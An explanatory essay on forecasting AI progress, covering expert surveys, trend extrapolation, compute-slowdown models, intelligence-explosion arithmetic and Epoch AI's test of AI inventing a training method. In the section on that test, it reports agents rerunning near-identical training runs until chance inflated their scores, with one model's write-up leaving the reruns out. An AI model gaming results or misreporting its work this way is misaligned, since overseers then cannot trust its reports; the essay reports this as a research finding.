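AI Impacts has repeatedly asked AI researchers when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In 2016 the combined answer gave a 50% chance by 2061. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) put the 50% date 37 years away, in about 2059, which was almost unchanged from 2016. The 2023 survey brought it forward to 2047. The release of ChatGPT between the last two surveys is the obvious explanation, though the surveys can't prove it.

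The answers are not very coherent. Sarma and colleagues note that respondents in 2023 gave 2116 as the date for the full automation of labour, down from 2164 a year earlier. But the respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply by 2047, and it is hard to see why automating every occupation should take another 69 years, even with slow adoption. Rewording a question can also shift the answers by 10 to 15 years, as much as the forecast for machines doing every task moved between 2022 and 2023. That change is more trustworthy than either date, because researchers answered the same question both times.

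Sarma and colleagues also find that surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates, and they take this agreement as a stronger signal than any one method gives. The shift may also mean that forecasters were slow to react. Someone who has used all the evidence can't predict the direction of their next revision, because if they could, they would make it now.

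The latest results come from a panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public that the Forecasting Research Institute surveys regularly. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that in April and May 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel's experts and other members would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the median expert gave a 25% chance of it happening by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Including the 20% chance that it doesn't happen this century, the overall chance reaches 50% in the late 2050s.

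That is surprisingly close to the 2016 answer, but the questions differ. The panel's definition requires AGI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The same experts also became more likely to expect large effects. Over nine months, the share who thought AI's impact by 2040 would most likely resemble electricity's rose from 38% to 53%.

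### Trend lines against judgement

The most direct comparison comes from the 2022 tournament, where individual superforecasters and experts failed to beat two simple formulas, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of participants' forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but there was still no evidence that it beat the trend formula. The comparison covers 38 questions, only some of them about AI. Many concerned rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, and formulas do well on both. Simple models had also beaten experts at forecasting energy costs.

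A formula can also correct an inconsistency in how people judge exponential growth. The panel's 2026 survey asked about the longest tasks, measured by how long they take humans, that AI would complete with 80% success on METR's test. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, which implies a doubling about every seven months, the same as the long-run trend. But the median expert did not expect eight hours until 2030. Going from 3.4 to eight hours is only 1.2 doublings, so this forecast implies that the doubling time would rise to about two and a half to three years.

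The experts may have had reasons to expect a slowdown, but their two answers also look as if they simply extended a curve for a few months and then flattened it. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR measured an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview, so nearly all of the rise that the experts had expected by December had already happened.

Forecasts that simply extended a trend have also been too low, but by less. When Gemini 3 Pro held the record on the Epoch Capabilities Index with a score of 154, one forecaster added a year's growth at the recent rate and predicted 169 for the end of 2026. Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174 in November, so the forecast was too low by about four months' progress. Forecasts of time horizons were less accurate. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports that its writer's January forecast for the end of the year already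 seemed clearly too conservative by early March.

Extrapolating from a sudden jump is much riskier. Anthropic reported in April that if its own version of the Epoch index changed slope at Claude Opus 4.6, scores had since risen 4.28 times as fast as before. One calculation multiplied the two months between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview by that figure, which gave about 8.6 months of ordinary progress. If the time horizon doubles every three months, that is 2.86 doublings, enough to raise the 50% horizon from about 12 hours for Opus 4.6 to an estimated 87 hours for Mythos Preview.

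METR measured Mythos Preview's 50% horizon as "at least 16 hours", which is near the limit of its test and doesn't rule out the estimate of 87 hours. The 80% horizon allows a better check. It was 3.1 hours, only twice the previous record, and doubling Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon would give about 24 hours. If Mythos Preview's success rate instead falls with task length as Claude Opus 4.5's did, its 80% horizon implies a 50% horizon of about 33 hours. Both methods are rough, but they suggest that the estimate was about three times too high. The estimate came with strong warnings about its uncertainty, and it depended on a slope that a single new model had largely determined.

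### A case where the past rate was the wrong guide

In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for a solution to each of seven famous problems, and mathematicians had solved one by 2025. In August and September of that year, LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), an earlier survey of the same expert panel, asked when AI would solve or substantially help to solve one of these Millennium Prize problems. The median forecasts were a 10% chance by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040.

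The short-term forecasts almost match the historical rate of one solution in 25 years. That rate is about 4% a year, which gives a 9% chance by the end of 2027 and 19% by the end of 2030. Many of the more sceptical forecasters cited this history. The more optimistic forecasters pointed to AI's Olympiad medals and to a statement by Google DeepMind's chief executive that his company was close to solving one of the problems.

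Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that in September 2026 OpenAI released a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November. AI had helped solve two of the problems within about 15 months of the survey. The old rate was based on how fast people worked without AI, so it was a poor guide once AI could do much of the mathematics.

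Other forecasters were just as surprised. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Yudkowsky as saying that a week before the proof, forecasters still predicted 2035 for Riemann. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) had a median of December 2035, but from only 17 forecasters. It also required the AI to work independently and the proof to appear in a peer-reviewed journal. The Riemann proof doesn't qualify because a mathematician guided the work.

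Specialists had little more warning. The Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating says in Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* (2026) that he never expected to see even a weaker version of the result in his lifetime. OpenAI's model proved the weaker version in October, six weeks before the full proof.

In 2012, Armstrong and Sotala argued that people can predict "grind", meaning steady work of a known kind, far better than insight. Their example of grind was Moore's law, and their example of insight was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The later record largely supports them. Trend extension has worked best on broad measures that rise through many small improvements, such as the Epoch index. It helped little in predicting the first Olympiad gold or the first Millennium problem, where AI had no earlier record to extend. Forecasts based on judgement were also poor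 for those events, but a forecaster who had looked for reasons the old rate might change would at least have given them a higher probability.

### Forecasters who changed their minds in 2026

*AI 2027*, a scenario that a group of forecasters published in April 2025, describes AI taking over AI research in 2027 and becoming superintelligent soon afterwards. By early 2026 the forecasters had moved their expected dates later. In January 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo's 10th-to-90th-percentile range for superintelligence was 2027 to 2195, and Eli Lifland's was 2028 to 2165. Ranges this wide reflect how uncertain the timing is, but almost nothing that happens in the next few years could show them to be wrong.

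Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, moved in the opposite direction. As Twyman recounts in *Daily AI Report from D.C.*, Wiblin concluded early in 2026 that AI was in a slump, then publicly retracted that view within months. He cited Anthropic's revenue, programmers' enthusiasm for Opus 4.5, and a time horizon that now seemed to double every four months instead of seven. Over two years, doubling every four months gives a 64-fold increase, compared with about 11-fold at the older rate. Twyman also notes that extending a curve too far can give absurd results, since Anthropic's revenue would equal world output by early 2028 if it kept growing at its recent rate.

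The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel announced a larger change to his forecast in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026). Earlier that year, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030, largely because it advanced so fast in mathematics. Two weeks later, in a debate Patel hosted, Ege Erdil gave a median of 2040 for full automation. Despite this longer forecast, Erdil saw about a 20% chance of an abrupt change, with AI improving itself beyond every human expert before 2029.

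Patel's reasoning depends on whether progress in mathematics will carry over to work whose results are harder to check. Readers can't yet use past accuracy to decide whose long-range forecasts to trust. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between how well people predicted events over the next few years and how much risk they saw from AI by 2100.

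## Models of why a trend speeds up, slows or jumps

Two forecasters can accept the same record of AI progress and still make predictions that differ by a decade, because they disagree about what caused that progress and a trend continues only as long as its causes do.

AI developers can improve a model by training it with more computation or by using computation more efficiently. They get more computation by spending more and by using chips that do more per dollar. They use it more efficiently by developing better algorithms, which takes researchers' time and also computation to test ideas. These gains multiply, so if training compute grows fourfold in a year and better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given result, the effect is the same as using eight times as much compute with the old algorithms. Researchers call the combined quantity effective compute.

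### How a slowdown in compute would carry through

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, modelled what would happen to METR's time horizon if computing power grew more slowly. In their model the time horizon depends on effective compute, and algorithms improve according to

yearly gain in efficiency = constant × *A*^(1 − β) × *E*^λ

where *A* is the efficiency of current algorithms and *E* is the compute that researchers use for experiments. λ measures how much extra experiments help, and β how quickly new ideas get harder to find.

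Dividing both sides by *A* gives a growth rate for *A* proportional to *E*^λ ÷ *A*^β. This rate falls when algorithms improve so fast that *A*^β grows faster than *E*^λ, and rises when *A*^β grows more slowly. It therefore settles at λ/β times the growth rate of *E*, so algorithmic progress also depends on growth in compute. If developers keep splitting their compute between training and experiments in the same proportions, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

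Whitfill and colleagues used Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models of different sizes to estimate the effect of training compute alone. A tenfold increase in compute made the time horizon about 2.8 times as long. Together with METR's trend, this implies that better algorithms cut the compute needed by a factor of about 3.5 a year, though the 95% interval runs from 1.9 to 37. The table applies the central figures to training compute that grows fivefold a year, or 2.3 doublings, and to compute that grows by half as many doublings.

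| Scenario | Yearly growth in compute | Yearly gain from algorithms | Doubling time of the time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent growth continues | 5× | 3.5× | 6.4 months |
| Compute slows, and algorithms slow with it | 2.2× | 1.9× | 12.8 months |
| Compute slows, but algorithms do not | 2.2× | 3.5× | 8.9 months |

Whitfill and colleagues assume that algorithmic progress slows too. When they added human researchers to the model, with staff growing at OpenAI's rate of 1.6-fold a year, halving the growth of compute still cut the growth of the time horizon by about 45%. But the evidence for the model is thin. It comes from two families of AI models, and their largest models gained slightly less from extra compute than the formula predicts.

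They then used OpenAI's spending projections, in which spending growth slows from about 2028. AI would reach a 50% success rate on one-month tasks in 2033, instead of 2029 on the old trend. At an 80% success rate, the delay would be seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the remaining doublings come after the slowdown. If the doubling time rises from seven months to 14, a milestone two doublings away arrives 14 months late, and one six doublings away arrives 42 months late.

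Progress since then may have made the slowdown matter less. METR counts a month of work as about 167 hours, which is 3.8 doublings above the 12 hours it estimated for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Those doublings would take until spring 2028 at the old seven-month pace, or until spring 2027 at the pace METR found since 2024 on its original tasks. Becker, who worked on the model, has since written that remarkable milestones will probably arrive before a compute slowdown has much effect.

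### Whether spending and chip supply can keep growing

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan up to $740 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to figures Fortune published in October. Tom's Hardware put their 2025 total at about $410 billion, so spending would grow by up to about 80%. If each dollar also buys about 49% more performance than a year earlier, as Epoch AI found for recent chips, that would buy up to about 2.7 times as much computing power. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports a similar rise in compute capacity, 2.6-fold in a year.

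Training compute for frontier models has been growing about fivefold a year, which is possible only while the largest training runs take a rising share of developers' research compute. Whitfill and colleagues put training at roughly a tenth of a developer's research compute. If research compute grew 2.6-fold a year while training compute grew fivefold, training would use all of it in about three and a half years. One developer can delay this by outspending its rivals, but all developers can't do that at once.

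The supply of chips is growing fast but still doesn't meet demand. Epoch AI estimates that the total computing power of the TPUs (AI chips designed by Google) that Broadcom shipped doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026. Data centres need both chips and electricity. China has abundant energy, but Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia has only about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee, because Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia and its best chips are less efficient.

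Money may become a limit sooner. If the four companies' spending kept growing by 80% a year, it would reach about $7.8 trillion in 2030. The PHLX index of chip shares lost a quarter of its value in October and November 2026, according to 24/7 Wall St. Reuters reported that investors were worried about financing, returns on AI spending and whether the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow the construction of data centres. A fall in share prices doesn't cancel existing orders, and The Next Web reported in October that five large technology companies had already committed more than $3 trillion to future spending. But it also reported that the building boom had pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow. Their operations no longer generate enough cash to cover their investment, so they are more exposed to investors' doubts than before.

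### How AI research by AI could bend the curve upward

Research labour is the one input that AI itself can supply. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers now log 3.1 days of agents' work for every eight hours of their own. In June the agents still did less work than the researchers. In an OpenAI survey, the median researcher would have given up 30% of the team's compute to keep coding agents for three months. The survey measures how much researchers value agents, not how much faster the models improve. Mowshowitz reports more direct evidence, an estimate by METR that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed.

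A single speed-up changes a trend's slope only once. For growth to keep accelerating, each improvement in AI has to speed up the next one. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, illustrate this with an imaginary AI system that writes one research paper a month on a fixed set of chips. After two months, its two papers have made software twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two such systems. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two systems need three months, so progress slows. If it takes three papers, they need a month and a half, so progress speeds up. The pace stays constant if each doubling takes exactly twice as much research as the one before.

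Eth and Davidson summarise this with a number, *r*, which is how many times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. One doubling of efficiency therefore requires cumulative effort to grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*), and the effort needed for each new doubling grows by the same factor. The AI workforce doubles in the meantime, so each doubling takes

2^(1/*r* − 1)

times as long as the last. The table starts from a first doubling of 12 months.

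| *r* | Second doubling (months) | Third doubling (months) | Fourth doubling (months) | Doublings completed in five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 14.3 | 17.0 | 20.2 | 3 |
| 1.0 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 5 |
| 1.2 | 10.7 | 9.5 | 8.5 | 6 |
| 3.0 | 7.6 | 4.8 | 3.0 | no limit |

If *r* is 3, the formula gives infinitely many doublings in less than three years. In reality, *r* would fall as software approached physical limits, though nobody knows how far away those are. If *r* is 1.2, the second doubling is only 11% shorter than the first, which current measures of software progress are too imprecise to detect.

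Progress can also be abrupt if *r* is below 1. Full automation would add a huge number of AI researchers at once, because the chips that train a model can run many copies of it. Eth and Davidson suggest that this might cut the doubling time from about six months to one or two. If the doubling time started at one month and *r* were 0.7, software would still improve about thirtyfold in less than a year before progress slowed.

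### Estimates of the returns to research

Researchers estimate *r* by comparing past growth in software efficiency with growth in research effort. Eth and Davidson collect several estimates, most from Epoch AI.

| Field | Central estimate of *r* |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (a method of optimisation) | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, efficiency in using data | 1.6 |
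| Boolean satisfiability | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

They consider image recognition the most relevant to modern AI, but its range is 0.8 to 2.4. The last figure is very rough. It comes from dividing a typical efficiency gain of 28% a year by the roughly 7% annual growth in the number of programmers and computer science graduates.

Eth and Davidson then adjust for gains that these estimates miss, such as better training after pretraining and entirely new abilities. This raises their best guess to between 1 and 4. They lower it to between 0.5 and 2 for the case where only software improves and the stock of chips stays fixed, a range that includes both acceleration and slowdown. Their adjustments are judgements, some as large as a factor of two, so we can't tell from the range which is more likely.

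The historical estimates may also be too high. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out that they come from years when computing power was growing quickly, so they may credit researchers with gains that depended on extra compute, such as much of the transformer's advantage. The estimates also measure how efficiently models are trained, while the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on how efficiently it can run them.

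### Why more AI researchers might not be enough

In the imaginary example, twice as many AI researchers write twice as many papers, but real AI researchers would have to share a limited number of chips for their experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data on four leading developers from 2014 to 2024 to estimate whether research labour can replace compute. They found that it can in one version of their model, but in another, which allowed for the growing size of frontier models, they found that each is of limited use without more of the other. Existing data therefore don't settle whether labour can replace compute, which the loop depends on.

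Eth and Davidson think AI researchers could partly work around a shortage of chips. Better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, and small experiments can help predict the results of large ones. OpenAI forecast some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. Careful AI researchers could also find mistakes before a run begins and stop unpromising runs early. The months needed to train each new model are another obstacle, but developers could use part of every efficiency gain to shorten training. A thirtyfold gain, for instance, would allow a model ten times as large to finish training in a third of the time. However, they acknowledge that growth in hardware has repeatedly let researchers work at new scales, where they could find easy improvements, and that a fixed stock of chips would not.

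People can be a bottleneck too. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* models research capacity as growing only as fast as effective compute or the spread of AI to tasks that only people can do now, whichever is slower. If people still had to do a fifth of the work at their old speed, research could go at most five times as fast, even if AI did the rest instantly. Help Net Security reports that agents at OpenAI still rarely did high-level planning.

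Naam concludes in *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?* that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. Naam still expects very fast progress, and admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI. METR's finding of a doubled pace at Anthropic doesn't settle whether the loop can sustain itself, because a lasting increase in speed is possible with *r* above or below 1.

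### Epoch AI's test of whether AI can invent a method

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, October 2026) reports a test of whether AI could do a whole research project unaided. Owen and Bye chose a recent training method in which a model learns from its own past mistakes. They asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, neither of which had seen the paper describing that method, to invent a method that improved on the same starting point. Each model had 3,000 hours of chip time and no internet access.

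Sol recovered 15% of the human method's gain, and Fable 5's method did not improve performance. On a generous reading, Sol recovered 35%, but its method made training much slower and seems to be copied from earlier work. Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, although both had noted in their records that this would inflate the results. Sol's write-up did not mention the repeated runs. A company that used such agents would need people to check everything they reported.

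Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, probably had the paper in their training data but still failed to match the original result, so having the idea was not the only difficulty. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement the published method and stopped after several poor experiments.

*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a similar failure. Agents had six days and thousands of dollars to answer the main questions of two unpublished papers, and the original researchers rejected both results. The reviewers found some of the agents' proposed directions impressive, but the agents quickly dropped them based on poor data. The agents also left more than half of their budget for AI use unspent.

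Three research projects are a small sample, and the reviewers of the two papers knew that AI had written them. Owen and Bye also note that recent models score far better than those of a year earlier would have. The results are compatible with METR's findings at Anthropic, because agents that can't invent a good method can still help people write code and run experiments. But the results are evidence that people were still doing an essential part of the research in 2026, and the feedback loop is weakest when that is the case.

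### How a new method can restart a flattening curve

AI progress can also speed up when someone finds a new way to improve models, as happened with reasoning training in 2024. S-curves fitted by Ge and colleagues suggest that gains from ordinary training were levelling off at the time. A new method can bring fast gains at first partly because developers have spent so little on it. If it uses 1% of a developer's training budget, the developer can use a hundred times as much of it while roughly doubling the total cost. After that, spending on it can grow only as fast as the budget does. Capability therefore rises steeply and then more slowly, even if each tenfold increase in compute is as useful as the last.

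A forecaster who sees a new method working can therefore estimate how much more progress it can bring. Predicting when the next method will arrive is much harder. Karpathy recalled two or three changes in about 15 years that transformed the whole field. If such changes come at random, three in 15 years is consistent with an average gap of anywhere from under two years to 24 years, so the chance of another within two years could be anywhere from 8% to 69%. Developers now spend far more on research than for most of those 15 years, which probably raises the chance, but nobody knows by how much.

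### Reasoning from the difficulty of a task

Erdil argues that forecasters should estimate how hard a task is instead of extrapolating from what AI can already do. The economist Daron Acemoglu took the second approach in 2024, when he estimated that AI would add 0.7% to economic output over ten years. He started from a study that found language models could automate about 20% of tasks, weighted by wages. He assumed that 23% of these, or 4.6% of all tasks, would be worth automating, and that automation would cut their cost by about 15%. Erdil considers this reasonable for slightly better versions of the models of the time. But the estimate leaves out the tasks those models could not do, which Erdil expects to produce most of the economic gains.

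Erdil's alternative starts from the human brain, which performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second. By the age of 30 a person has lived about a billion seconds, so a sufficiently good algorithm should be able to learn what a person knows with about 10²⁴ operations. Frontier models passed that level around 2023, but they lack such an algorithm. Evolution found one through a search that, given physical limits, took at most about 10⁴⁵ operations.

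Suppose AI developers have used up to 10³⁰ operations so far, and the number needed to find the algorithm is equally likely to be any power of ten between 10³⁰ and 10⁴⁵. If the total grows a thousandfold by 2030, it will cover three of those 15 powers of ten, which gives a 20% chance of success. Erdil halves this to 10% to allow for errors in the model, then says the true chance should be significantly higher because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more compute. The answer depends largely on the assumption that every power of ten is equally likely, and there is little evidence for that assumption. The calculation is still a good reason to take the possibility of human-level AI by 2030 seriously, though it is a poor basis for a precise probability.

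The same reasoning predicts which tasks AI will master first. Evolution gave people very efficient algorithms for seeing and moving, but not for science, so Erdil expected scientific reasoning to be easier to automate than many economists thought. AI's results in mathematics in 2026 fit this prediction, though the tasks AI did well in 2016 would not have suggested it.

Those who trust trends, such as Becker, reply that the trend has usually predicted progress better than people's own guesses. If, as Becker assumes, different abilities improve at similar rates, a skill that AI performs badly today still follows the trend, but from a lower level. A trend in a broad measure also allows for some surprises, because past breakthroughs helped to produce it. METR's trend since 2019 includes the arrival of reasoning models, so extending it means assuming that new methods will keep arriving about as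 often as before.

This reply is strongest for abilities on which models already score above zero, and Erdil agrees that extrapolation often works better there. When every model scores zero, a forecaster can't tell where AI is on the trend line, and so can't predict a date even with the correct growth rate.
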